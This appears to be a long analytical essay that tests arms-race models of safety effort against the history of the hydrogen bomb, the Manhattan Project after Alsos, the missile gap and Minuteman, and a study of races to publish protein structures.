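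In November 1952 the United States tested a fusion device with a yield of 10 megatons (equivalent to 10 million tons of TNT), as well as an ordinary fission bomb of half a megaton. The Soviet test of August 1953 also involved fusion, but its yield was only some tens of times that of a standard atomic bomb. The website sakharov.space, which is about the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, gives the yield as 0.4 megatons, less than that of the American fission bomb. The Soviets first tested a true Super, with a yield of a few megatons, in November 1955.

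In York's "worst plausible" history, the Soviet tests happen on the same dates and the Americans begin their own crash programme only after the August 1953 test. The real programme took about 33 months from Truman's announcement to the first test, so at the same pace the Americans would have tested a Super in the spring of 1956. York thinks better computers and earlier fusion experiments would probably have shortened this, and gives a range from September 1955 to April 1956. The Soviet Union would therefore have led by about five months at most. York argues that such a lead would have meant little, because it usually takes much longer to turn a successful test into many weapons, and the Americans had greater capacity to produce them.

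In the history he considers most probable, the Soviets lack the encouragement of the American success and the clues in its fallout, so they do not test a Super until 1957 or 1958, and the Americans still test one first.

York had the benefit of hindsight, whereas in January 1950 nobody knew how the Soviet programme would turn out. John Manley, the associate director of Los Alamos, had told his staff in October 1949 that American ignorance of Soviet efforts was "so nearly complete" that they should stop assuming any timetable. But part of York's argument does not need hindsight. The General Advisory Committee pointed out that same October that the United States could answer an attack with its large stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi added that American instruments would very probably detect another country's test. Their proposal resembles the arrangement in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*,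 where the threat to race after a breach can sustain restraint. York's dates suggest that the United States could have tolerated the delay before it found out about a breach.

### Would Soviet leaders have held back?

Alvarez recalled Oppenheimer telling him that the Soviets would build the Super if, and only if, the United States did. Sakharov, whose ideas were behind the first Soviet hydrogen bombs, thought this kind of hope was mistaken. EncycloSearch quotes his view that Soviet leaders might have seen an American renunciation as "a clever feint". According to *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he also dismissed the kind of agreement Fermi and Rabi wanted.

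Sakharov was a young physicist at the time and took no part in Stalin's decisions, so his account is more reliable on the programme itself than on what Soviet leaders would have done. But the dates support his account. The American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design* reports that in June 1948 the authorities assigned Igor Tamm, with a group that included Sakharov, to help study whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. This was 19 months before Truman's announcement, so the announcement did not start Soviet thinking about the weapon.

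The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) makes a broader version of Sakharov's objection. It argues that the popular action-reaction account of arms races treats America's opponents as "benign cogs" who arm only because the United States does and would stop if it stopped. That criticism applies to Oppenheimer's remark to Alvarez but not to contest models as a group. Tan, for example, assumes that the rival will go ahead whatever its competitor does.

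Even if Sakharov is right, that doesn't refute York, because York's two histories already assume that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint. York hoped that a delay might have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms limitation, were both in power. But he put the chance of such a success at well below 50 percent, and he argued for waiting mainly on the grounds that the United States would have lost little by it.

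The gap between the two countries' first successful hydrogen bomb tests also depends on which Soviet test counts. It is about 10 months if the bomb tested in August 1953 was a hydrogen bomb. *Sakharov's H-bomb* classifies it as a boosted fission bomb, which makes the gap three years. According to sakharov.space, the same test enabled the Soviet Union to "break ahead" in the arms race. Agencies that want money have a reason to prefer the shorter gap.

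### Does a budget follow the rival or last year's budget?

We can learn how officials argued from a single decision, but a long series of budgets might show what usually mattered. *Evaluating Alternative Foreign Policy Decision-Making Models* (Ostrom, 1977) compares an arms-race model with an organisational one, using annual American defence spending from 1954 to 1973.

The arms-race model descends from the work of Lewis Richardson, a British scientist who described arming as a response to a rival. In a simple version,

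Change in spending = k × (rival's spending) − a × (own spending) + g

where k is the strength of the reaction, a is the burden of existing arms and g is a lasting grievance or ambition. The organisational model follows Otto Davis, Michael Dempster and Aaron Wildavsky, who explained budgets by simple rules. An agency asks for a fixed multiple of what it got last year, and Congress grants a fixed share of the request. The rival does not appear anywhere.

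Ostrom used each model to make two sets of forecasts. The historical forecasts cover the years used to fit the model. The ex post forecasts are a stricter test because they cover later years, whose outcomes were already known but not used in the fitting. He treated the models as competing but allowed that both could be partly right.

Comparing the organisational model with the arms-race model requires years in which the rival's spending departed from its trend. Suppose that two states each spend 100 and that the rival's spending grows by 4.5% a year. Under the organisational model, an agency that asks for 10% more than last year and gets 95% of its request receives 104.5. Under the arms-race model, with k = 0.2, a = 0.155 and g = 0, spending changes by 20 − 15.5 = 4.5, which also gives 104.5. The two forecasts stay identical as long as the rival's spending keeps growing at 4.5%.

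If the rival cuts its spending to 75, the arms-race model gives a change of 15 − 15.5 = −0.5, so the budget falls to 99.5, while the organisational model still gives 104.5. One abrupt cut therefore helps more in telling the models apart than 20 years of steady growth. Between 1954 and 1973, American spending also rose because of the Vietnam War, which neither model includes.

American officials had to estimate Soviet spending, and some of the agencies that produced the estimates had budgets that depended on them. A strong correlation between American budgets and estimated Soviet spending could arise because Soviet spending drove American budgets, or because an agency adjusted its estimate to suit the budget it wanted.

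### Two governments that innovated differently

The unitary-actor assumption may fit the Soviet Union better than the United States. In *Innovation and the Arms Race*, Evangelista drew on memoirs of weapons designers, declassified intelligence, papers of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and Khrushchev's taped recollections. He found that new American weapons usually began "from the bottom", with military officials and researchers in companies and government laboratories. In the centralised Soviet system, new weapons came "from the top", in response to developments abroad.

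His dissertation, *Technological innovation and the arms race*, compares the two countries' decisions about tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, and reaches the same view of the American side. It attributes the differences partly to the relative strength of state and society in each country, and partly to how each organised military research.

If Evangelista is right, a contest model describes the Soviet government, which was reacting to its rival, better than the American one. The two countries' weapons programmes would still grow together, because the Soviets would be copying the Americans, and a historian who saw only the totals might conclude that both were racing. The order of events would be more informative, because American projects should often begin without a Soviet advance to provoke them, while Soviet projects should begin after news from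 abroad.

The hydrogen bomb only partly fits Evangelista's account. Scientists promoted it from below, but they had no success until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. The Soviet biological weapons programme fits less well, because it began without a foreign rival and a scientist, Ovchinnikov, lobbied for its later expansion.

### When a divided government behaves like one person

Hudson (2005) observes that most theories of international relations approximate the state, or whatever unit makes the decision, as a unitary rational actor. Modellers usually reply that even if nobody in the government reasons as the equations describe, the model will still predict the direction of change correctly as long as the government behaves as if one person had weighed the options.

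A model can predict average spending correctly even if bargaining among agencies distorts individual decisions. Suppose that one sensible decision-maker would spend 100 on a programme when the rival is close and 80 when it is far behind, and that bargaining is equally likely to add or subtract 10 each time. The average budget is still 20 lower when the rival is far behind, as the model predicts. In one comparison out of four, though, the budget would be 90 both times, and a historian who studied only that case could wrongly conclude that the rival's position made no difference.

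The defence holds even if decisions are steadily biased. If an air force always gets 15 more than the sensible amount, spending falls from 115 to 95 when the sensible amount falls from 100 to 80. The model still predicts the direction of the change correctly, though it gets the level of spending wrong.

The historical test fails when the bias depends on the condition the historian is studying. An agency that depends on the race for its funding has more to lose when the threat fades, so it may lobby harder then. Suppose the programme would cost 100 without lobbying when the rival is close, and 80 when the rival is far behind. If the agency wins an extra 5 in the first case and an extra 25 in the second, the programme costs 105 in both. A historian would see no response to the rival, even though every official acted sensibly from their own point of view.

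Control over estimates can do more damage. In the basic race with known capabilities, the leader's safety effort is the capability gap divided by enmity, capped at 1. Suppose enmity is 0.5, the true gap widens from 0.2 to 0.4, and the leader's government applies the formula to whatever gap its intelligence agency reports.

| What the agency reports | Safety effort when the true gap is 0.2 | Safety effort when the true gap is 0.4 |
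|---|---|---|
| The true gap | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Half the true gap | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Always 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.15 at first, then 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If an agency always reports half the real gap, the government is less careful but still adds precautions as its rival falls further behind. If the agency reports a gap of 0.1 whatever it finds, the government's precautions no longer depend on the real gap. In the last row, the agency exaggerates the rival's progress more as the rival falls further behind, so the government drops precautions when, according to the model, it should add them.

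The formula still works if the historian uses the perceived gap, but the advice that follows from the model changes. Sharing information about capabilities, as Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest, would achieve little if the agency that receives it keeps reporting what suits it.

Something close to this happened in October 1949. Lawrence and Alvarez based their warning to McMahon on one Soviet physicist's expertise and on the argument that the Soviets had every incentive to build the Super first. A week later McMahon told the AEC that there was reason to fear the Soviets had given the weapon top priority. A commissioner who heard from all three men might have counted one guess as several reports. York dates the high-priority Soviet programme to late 1949 or early 1950, so the guess about priority may have been nearly right, but it did not come from intelligence. Lawrence could have been sincere,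 and the campaign's promise of a large new reactor project for Berkeley would have made the warning easier for him to believe.

Manley's advice to Los Alamos shows another weakness in the defence. Since nobody knew how fast the Soviets were moving, he wanted a rate of progress "limited only by our resources". A laboratory that follows this rule works at full capacity whether its rival is one year behind or five. It may have adopted the rule because of the rival, but its behaviour then no longer depends on what the rival does.

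If each member of a committee becomes keener on a weapon as the rival advances, a majority vote will move the same way, and the committee will look like one person. In 1949 some members of the government became keener on the hydrogen bomb and others more opposed, so the direction depended on whose opinion counted. The unitary-actor model gives the right direction in this case largely because Truman, Acheson and the Joint Chiefs all leaned the same way.

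### How to tell rivalry from momentum

A programme can look the same for years whether rivalry or internal momentum drives it. Historians can distinguish the two causes only when the rival changes and the domestic coalition behind the programme does not, or the reverse.

| Observation | If rivalry drives the programme | If internal momentum drives it |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's programme shrinks while the same officials stay in charge | Spending or haste falls once the news arrives | The programme continues, perhaps with a new justification |
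| A new president or committee chairman arrives while the rival stays the same | Little changes | The programme grows or shrinks |
| Two agencies estimate the rival, and only one would gain from a large threat | The estimates are similar, or the government follows the disinterested one | The interested agency's estimate is higher, and the government follows it |
| Planning papers from before the rival's advance come to light | The project was small or absent | The project was already under way, and its supporters used the advance to get money |

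The last row separates two American tests from 1951. One was of a "booster", in which a little fusion fuel makes a fission bomb more efficient, and the other was a larger fusion experiment. York points out that Los Alamos had planned the booster test before the Soviet bomb test, while the larger experiment was a reaction to it. Counting both as reactions would overstate the effect of rivalry.

Autumn 1949 comes close to the ideal comparison, since the Soviet programme advanced suddenly and many of the same Americans were in place before and after. But the news also enlarged the coalition behind the Super. Lawrence had paid little, if any, attention to the weapon until October, and by the end of the month he was one of its most powerful advocates. An advance by the rival gives the country a reason to hurry and the programme's supporters a better argument, so we would expect a faster programme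 whether rivalry or momentum was driving it.

Cases where a country learns that its rival is weaker than expected are a sharper test, because the country then has a reason to slow down and the programme's supporters have a reason to resist. For example, American officials settled the size of the Minuteman missile force after learning that they had overestimated the Soviet force.

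## Did states change course when they learned that the rival was behind?

The United States twice discovered that a rival it feared was far behind. In late 1944 its agents found that Germany had no atomic bomb, and in September 1961 its analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had only a few intercontinental missiles. These discoveries allow the most direct historical test of contest models, because beliefs about the rival changed at a roughly known date while most of the officials, laboratories and weapons stayed the same. Germany's decision in 1942 not to build a bomb is also relevant, although German leaders learned much less about the Allies.

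In the basic race, a leader should take more care when it learns that its lead is wider than it thought. With an enmity of 0.6, a state that believes it leads by 0.15 chooses a safety effort of 0.25. If it learns that it leads by 0.45, it should raise this to 0.75, and with a lead of 0.6 or more it should take every precaution. A state that thought it was behind should also take more care when it learns that it leads, because the leader takes more care than the follower.

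In all of these cases, a state that learns its rival is behind can keep building without contradicting the model, because winning is still worth more to it than losing. Its behavior contradicts the model if it knew of a precaution it had not yet taken and still built with no more care than before.

### Germany in 1942

In June 1942 German leaders decided against an industrial programme to build a bomb. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, Albert Speer and the physicists expected it to take three to four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the raw materials and workers for other weapons. Research continued on a small scale, but the Nuclear Museum says that by the end of the year the Germans had decided a bomb project was unlikely to succeed.

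These leaders had not learned that the Allies were behind. They seem to have assumed that if Germany could not finish a bomb during the war, the Americans could not either. But their decision is poor evidence of what they thought about the Allies. Suppose a bomb finished in time was worth 100 to Germany, and the programme cost 10 and had a 5% chance of finishing in time. The expected benefit is 5, which is less than the cost, so Germany should decline whether the Allies are a year ahead or have not started.

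The Farm Hall transcripts offer some evidence of what German scientists believed. From July 1945, British intelligence held ten of them at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. When they heard about Hiroshima on 6 August, Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the Americans had used an atomic bomb, which suggests he had thought the Allies were no closer to one than Germany was. But this is evidence of his beliefs in August 1945, not in June 1942, and he did not decide how Germany used its steel and labour.

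Later remarks in the transcripts are less reliable than Heisenberg's first reaction, which he had no time to prepare. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, Heisenberg's close collaborator, soon suggested that the German physicists had failed to build a bomb because they had not really wanted to succeed. Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, told him he did not believe it. Weizsäcker already knew that the Americans had succeeded, and he had every reason to prefer a moral explanation for the German failure to a technical one. The Federation of American Scientists still presents a version of his idea as fact, writing that German physicists quietly agreed to play down the possibility of a bomb. The surviving record also consists mostly of passages that the British selected and translated.

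The American search for a German bomb ended in April 1945 at the village of Haigerloch, where the searchers found only a failed reactor experiment. NIST, the American standards agency, says that the Germans had begun with a two-year lead. If German leaders in 1942 had believed they had such a lead, the basic race model would have predicted a careful German programme. It does not predict that they would give up, because it assumes that they take part in the race.

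### How the Americans learned about Germany

American fear of a German bomb was greatest in the middle of 1942. That June the physicist Arthur Compton warned his superiors that Germany might drop atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before the American bombs would be ready. He had no intelligence to support this and assumed that the Germans knew as much as the Americans did.

The fear then faded over about two years. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German project was making no real progress, and FAS says British scientists knew this by that summer. General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project, was not convinced. In January 1944 he agreed that a German atomic attack was unlikely but would not rule it out. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a group of congressmen in February that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy.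 When he briefed some of them again in June, he spoke of the race in the past tense.

The strongest evidence that Germany was behind came from Alsos, a mission that followed the advancing armies to find out what German scientists had done. The Concord Review's *A German Bomb* (2023) reports that Alsos agents searched the University of Strasbourg in November 1944 and seized Weizsäcker's papers and letters, which Groves later praised to Allied headquarters. Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of Alsos, later called these papers "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons (quoted in the US Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*). Groves seems to have accepted this by early December.

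The Trinity test took place on 16 July 1945, more than seven months after Groves had accepted that there was no German bomb and more than two months after Germany surrendered.

If the basic race model describes the American project, its managers should have used some of that time to take more care. The work does not seem to have slowed. An article in the CERN Courier describes "a race against the clock" at Los Alamos to assemble the bombs, although Germany's defeat was imminent. Spending peaked in 1944, at about 0.4% of national income, but the later fall is poor evidence that the work slowed. The builders had finished most of the uranium and plutonium factories by 1945, so the project would have cost less that year even if its managers had still feared Germany.

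There is also little sign of new precautions against a global catastrophe. Ord suggests that a second team could have checked the calculations on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. In December 1944 the project still had seven months before the Trinity test to do this, with no danger that Germany would get ahead. Officials did take some local precautions. When there were thunderstorms, they delayed the test by 90 minutes, partly because rain could have brought radioactive fallout down on people nearby. But they would probably have accepted such a short delay even with a close rival.

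This evidence counts against the basic race model only if the officials thought there was still some danger to reduce. According to Hans Bethe, the physicists had ruled out igniting the atmosphere in 1942. If everyone had agreed with him, they would have seen no such danger left to reduce, and learning that Germany was behind could not have led them to do more about it.

### Rotblat and the colleagues who stayed

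Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, left the project in December 1944 and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He writes in *Rotblat Account*, reprinted by the Nuclear Museum, that he had joined to prevent a Nazi victory, so his work lost its purpose when he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb.

Rotblat's explanation of why his colleagues stayed is more useful for testing the models, because none of the motives he describes depends on a fear that somebody else would finish first. He says the most common reason was scientific curiosity. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed that most scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

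His account has weaknesses. Rotblat did not publish it until 1985, and he said then that he had left out personal elements of some importance. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports the view of Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the project pushed Rotblat out. Rotblat's wife was trapped in occupied Poland, he had refused to take British or American nationality, and James Chadwick, the head of the British group, wanted to simplify a dispute with Groves over foreign scientists. If Brown is right, Rotblat's departure is much weaker evidence that people changed course when they learned the truth about Germany. Brown's view does not affect what Rotblat reports about his colleagues' motives.

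Many of those colleagues may not have known what Alsos had found. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, writes that Groves tried to limit the news so that the scientists would keep working. The security staff also forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons for leaving. A physicist who had not heard of the discovery and still feared Germany in February 1945 could not have become more careful because of it. This explanation does not work after Germany's surrender on 8 May.

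### Does fear of Germany explain the risk at Trinity?

Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the decision to press on despite the fear of ignition partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. But that uncertainty was gone by July 1945, because the Allies had occupied Germany and captured its leading nuclear physicists. Fear of a German bomb could have affected earlier decisions about how thoroughly to check for ignition, but it cannot directly explain the decision to carry out the test.

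Their other evidence is Albert Einstein's remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail. They say he wrote this to President Roosevelt, but they cite a 1947 issue of *Newsweek*, and Roosevelt had died in April 1945. Einstein was explaining why he had urged Roosevelt to act in 1939. He had no part in planning the test, so his regret is evidence about how the project began.

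A weaker form of the claim is more plausible. Fear of Germany helped persuade the American government to build the factories, and once they existed, stopping would save much less. Suppose a project costs 100 and its result would be worth 40. It is not worth starting, but once the government has spent 70, it can finish for another 30 and come out 10 ahead of stopping. This explains why the Americans continued, but not why they would neglect a cheap precaution.

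The war with Japan explains the hurry better. According to the CERN Courier, it was common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb, so there was no race with Japan. But officials expected each additional month of war to kill many people. In the basic race model, speed matters only if it changes who wins, so the model leaves out this reason to hurry, which a government at war can have even without a competitor.

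The Soviet Union was a possible future competitor. Rotblat recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Wellerstein finds this believable but somewhat "too perfect". The timing of the Trinity test gives some support to a Soviet motive, because President Truman was due to begin talks with Stalin at Potsdam the next day, 17 July. But replacing Germany with the Soviet Union still doesn't make the basic race model fit. The first Soviet test was four years away, and if American officials knew that they had a long lead, the model predicts a low safety effort only if enmity was very high.

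### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Soviets had tested one in August 1957, shortly before they launched Sputnik. That December, CIA analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would have up to ten prototypes ready for use sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959 (CIA, 1957).

The larger missile numbers from these years are easy to mistake for predictions. According to a 1958 estimate in the US State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. A footnote explains that the analysts picked both numbers arbitrarily to illustrate how many missiles Soviet industry could produce. A historian who took 500 as the expected size of the Soviet force would exaggerate how far behind officials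 thought the United States was.

By August 1960 the analysts were making real forecasts, but they disagreed. The US State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* set out three possible Soviet programmes, each endorsed by different agencies. The table shows how the forecasts fell over the next year.

| Date and source of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1963 |
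|---|---|---|
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| May 1961, CIA | 50–100 | Possibly as many as 450 |
| September 1961, most agencies | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | About 50 | About 250 |

Satellite photographs gave American analysts the decisive evidence that the Soviet Union was not hiding large numbers of missiles. The CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of documents and essays on the missile gap, reports that the first fully successful Corona satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. Analysts had to rule out hidden missiles across an enormous country, and as coverage improved, many suspected sites turned out to have none. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, also reported in the spring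 of 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing.

The analysts combined the new evidence in an estimate of 21 September 1961, published in the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They thought Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs while developing a better one. Even then, the analysts claimed good coverage of only a little more than half of the most likely areas. The CIA's history concludes that the United States was ahead by 1961 and probably as early as 1959.

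September 1961 is a less precise date than it seems. By May, the CIA had already lowered its figure for 1961 from 150 to between 50 and 100, according to its *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, may have changed his mind even earlier. TIME's *The Missile Gap Flap* describes the embarrassment after he told reporters at a briefing, soon after taking office, that there was no missile gap.

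*Promise and Power* (Shapley, 2013), a biography of McNamara, describes faster production of the Polaris submarine missile as the quickest way to close the missile gap. Kennedy ordered one acceleration on 30 January 1961 and announced another on 28 March, with a goal of 464 missiles. If the administration still believed in the gap, this looks like an attempt to catch up. But if McNamara meant what he told reporters in February, the second acceleration came after he had learned that the United States was not behind.

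### Why the United States built 1,000 Minuteman missiles

Two days after the September estimate, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* set out a plan for 150 Minuteman missiles in 1963 and 900 by 1967. Minuteman was a new ICBM that the Air Force kept in protected underground silos. A later memorandum, *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, recommended keeping the force at "the previously approved level of 1,000 missiles". The United States approved a very large force after learning that the Soviet one was tiny.

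McNamara's main explanation was that the United States could not be sure the Soviet Union would not build up its forces. In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, he said this was why the United States had more weapons than it needed. His explanation was partly hindsight, but the September 1961 estimate supports it. Its analysts believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBM launchers and could add 100 or even 150 a year from about 1963. Starting with 100 in mid-1963, the Soviets would have had between 500 and 700 by mid-1967 at those rates. An official choosing the American force for 1967 therefore had to consider a much narrower gap than the latest photographs showed.

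The forecast for 1963 was also fairly accurate. According to a later estimate published by the US State Department, the Soviet Union had between 105 and 120 operational ICBM launchers on 1 October 1963. It was building ICBMs, but more slowly than the Americans had feared.

There was also political pressure for a large force. Gresham, writing for the Warfare History Network, says that the Strategic Air Command pressed for 10,000 Minuteman missiles. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, reports that Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, questioned whether the country needed such a large missile force. McNamara's 1,000 missiles were a large increase, but he still held the Air Force far below 10,000. It isn't possible to say how much of that restraint came from the new intelligence without knowing what he would have approved if the gap had been real.

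None of these numbers measures safety effort. They show only that the American build-up continued after the United States learned of the Soviet weakness. The basic race model did not predict that the build-up would end.

### Did the United States become more careful?

The best evidence of greater care is *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, which the budget director, Kermit Gordon, wrote two years after the revised estimate. Gordon recommended slowing production of the improved Minuteman to leave more time for testing and produce a more reliable missile. This would reduce the operational force in mid-1966 by at most about 4%. He added that more and more people recognised that further additions to the strategic forces would "serve no useful purpose".

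Gordon's proposal resembles the trade-off in the basic race, because the country would give up some performance in return for more testing, and could do so because it already had enough weapons. But he wanted to save money and avoid expensive repairs, and a missile that works reliably when launched could still go off by accident. Gordon also thought that Congress might "now" accept a slower build-up, which suggests that politics had previously prevented one.

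A better-known example is Kennedy's June 1962 order to fit coded locks, later called permissive action links, to American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe. Nobody could arm a locked weapon without the code. The order came nine months after the revised missile estimate, which fits the prediction that a leader who discovers a wide gap becomes more careful. The locks also gave up some readiness for safety, because a lost code or a failed message could have stopped soldiers from using the weapons in time.

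The motives fit less well. The main concern was control over weapons stationed with allied forces, some of them on allied aircraft with only a few American guards. Members of Congress saw these arrangements on a visit to Europe in late 1960 and warned Kennedy about them early in 1961. The US State Department's *List of Documents* includes a record of a conversation about the "safety and stability of nuclear weapons" on 21 February 1961, seven months before the revised estimate. So officials were already worried about safety when most intelligence agencies still believed that the Soviet Union had far more missiles than it did. The crash of an American bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs in North Carolina in January 1961 gave them another reason to worry.

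The location of the locks also counts against this explanation. If the Americans had become more cautious because they learned that the Soviet Union had fewer long-range missiles than they thought, they should have put the first locks on their own ICBMs. They installed them in Europe, where they had not learned that the Soviet Union was weak. In September 1961 analysts drastically cut their estimate of the Soviet missiles that could reach the United States, but kept their estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe.

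American officials chose to protect Minuteman missiles in silos because they feared a strong Soviet force, before the revised estimate showed that it was weak. The US State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* had already considered how protected American missiles would increase the number that the Soviets needed for a successful attack. A missile that can survive an attack also gives a president more time to find out whether a warning is false, but the discovery that the Soviets were behind did not prompt the choice of silos.

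Some officials apparently saw a wide lead as an opportunity. The American Prospect (1994) published a record of a July 1961 meeting at which military and intelligence leaders briefed Kennedy on plans for a surprise nuclear attack. The magazine says that some Air Force and CIA leaders apparently expected the United States to have enough missiles by late 1963 for a successful first strike. The briefing doesn't show that Kennedy adopted the plan, and the magazine's interpretation depends on a short record of one meeting. But if it is right, a wider lead made some officials more interested in using the weapons. The basic race model excludes this possibility by assuming that the winner's lead affects only how carefully it finishes the technology.

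### Belfield's argument that both races were mistakes

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risk at Cambridge, argues that the United States rushed to build both the atomic bomb and the ICBM because of false beliefs about its rivals. Hitler had decided against a large bomb programme in 1942, and the Soviet Union did not build a large ICBM force in the late 1950s. In a short version of the argument published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Belfield argues that better intelligence could have delayed both weapons, and that governments should check whether they are in a race before they speed up.

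The argument's main facts are correct. American officials greatly overestimated both rivals, and these errors helped win support for larger programmes. Even the Army and Navy, whose estimates were the lowest, expected about 50 Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961. However, the article incorrectly says that the 1961 National Intelligence Estimate counted exactly four Soviet ICBMs, a figure from the memoir of the former nuclear adviser Daniel Ellsberg. The September estimate gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers.

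A false belief can still lead to a reasonable decision. The article accepts that American scientists were right to support the bomb project in 1942, given what they knew. If a German monopoly on the bomb would have done the Allies harm equal to 100 times the cost of the Manhattan Project, and an American bomb would have prevented that harm, the project was worth starting at any probability of a German bomb above 1%. The Americans could not have known in 1942 that the true probability was so low, because they did not yet have agents in German laboratories. The case against continuing is much stronger in December 1944, after the Strasbourg papers had removed the original reason for the project.

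It is also unclear whether better intelligence would have changed much. In both cases the Americans eventually got accurate information about their rivals and kept building. If fear of a gap had been the only reason for the missile programme, the programme should have slowed sharply after September 1961. Belfield could reply that a large programme is harder to stop than to prevent, because once it is under way it has factories, staff and supporters. This is plausible, but the discoveries of 1944 and 1961 can't confirm it. Both came after the programmes were well under way, so neither shows what officials would have done if they had known the truth at the start.

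In the missile case, the United States also misjudged who was ahead, but it did have a real rival. The Soviet Union was testing a second generation of ICBMs in 1961 and had more than 100 launchers two years later. Under the basic race model, a leader whose rival is far behind should take more care and keep going. Germany in 1944, by contrast, had no bomb programme that could have overtaken the American one. If there was no other rival, the model would predict complete safety.

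| Case | Predicted change | Observed change | Rival explanations | Strength of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1942 | None that the basic race can specify, because it assumes that states have already entered | No industrial programme, only small-scale research | Expected delay of three to four years; shortages of materials and workers | Very weak: German leaders did not discover that the Allies were behind |
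| United States after Alsos, 1944–45 | More precautions once Germany was out of the race | No clear increase, and Trinity went ahead after Germany's surrender | The war with Japan; money already spent; the future Soviet rival; a belief that ignition was impossible | Moderate on whether fear of Germany explains the haste at Trinity; weak on safety effort |
| United States after the missile estimate of September 1961 | More precautions, but not necessarily fewer missiles | 1,000 Minuteman missiles; locks on weapons in Europe; a proposal in 1963 for slower production and more testing | Fear of a later Soviet build-up; Congress and the Air Force; control over weapons with allied forces; saving money | Moderate on whether the discovery stopped the build-up; weak on safety effort |

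## Do contests with better records give a better test?

Historians of the bomb and missile programmes have only a few large decisions to study, each with several possible causes. Scientists have raced to publish first thousands of times, and those small races have dates and measured results. Drug companies keep internal budgets, and economists can run their own contests in a laboratory. None of these better-recorded contests could end in a global catastrophe, so they test only part of a model of a risky race. AI companies are closer to what the models describe, and they can still decide what to record.

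### Racing to publish a protein

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. A biologist collects X-ray data from a protein crystal and fits a model of the protein's shape to the data. Taking more time usually gives a better result, but another team may publish first, and she can't see how far along that team is.

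Biologists deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records dates for each structure and scores its quality on several measures. The two economists could therefore measure things that historians of weapons programmes usually have to guess.

| Quantity | How Hill and Stein measured it |
|---|---|
| Competition | Whether another team was working on an identical structure at the same time |
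| Potential, or how much credit the project could bring | Citations predicted from facts known beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it |
| Speed | Years between collecting the data and depositing the structure |
| Quality | An index of three technical scores, one of which is the resolution of the data |

Their model predicts that important proteins attract more teams, so biologists will rush the work and do it worse. To check this, they compared high-potential projects (at the 90th percentile of potential) with low-potential ones (at the 10th). Their main sample has 16,215 structures from ordinary university and company laboratories. About 6% of low-potential projects were in a visible race, and the share was almost four percentage points higher for high-potential projects. Biologists finished high-potential projects about two and a half months sooner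 than low-potential ones, which typically took 1.8 years. The high-potential structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If the scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size takes a structure from the middle of the field to the bottom quarter.

Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of each molecule, in case important proteins are harder to work out, but this reduced the gap in quality by only about 10%. The gap shrank to about 0.5 standard deviations, but remained, when they compared projects led by the same scientist. In that comparison, the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

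A better check uses structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they had less reason to fear being beaten. If the structures of important proteins were worse only because those proteins were harder to work on, quality should fall just as much in these groups.

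| Change from a low-potential to a high-potential protein | Time taken | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laboratories | About 2.5 months less | 0.65 standard deviations lower |
| Structural-genomics groups | About 2 months more | 0.26 lower |
| Difference between them | About 4 months | 0.39 |

Quality also fell in the structural-genomics groups, but by less than half as much, and they spent more time on important proteins rather than less. Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition is the difference between the two declines, about 0.4. They think this is probably too low, because the structural-genomics groups may also have cared a little about being first.

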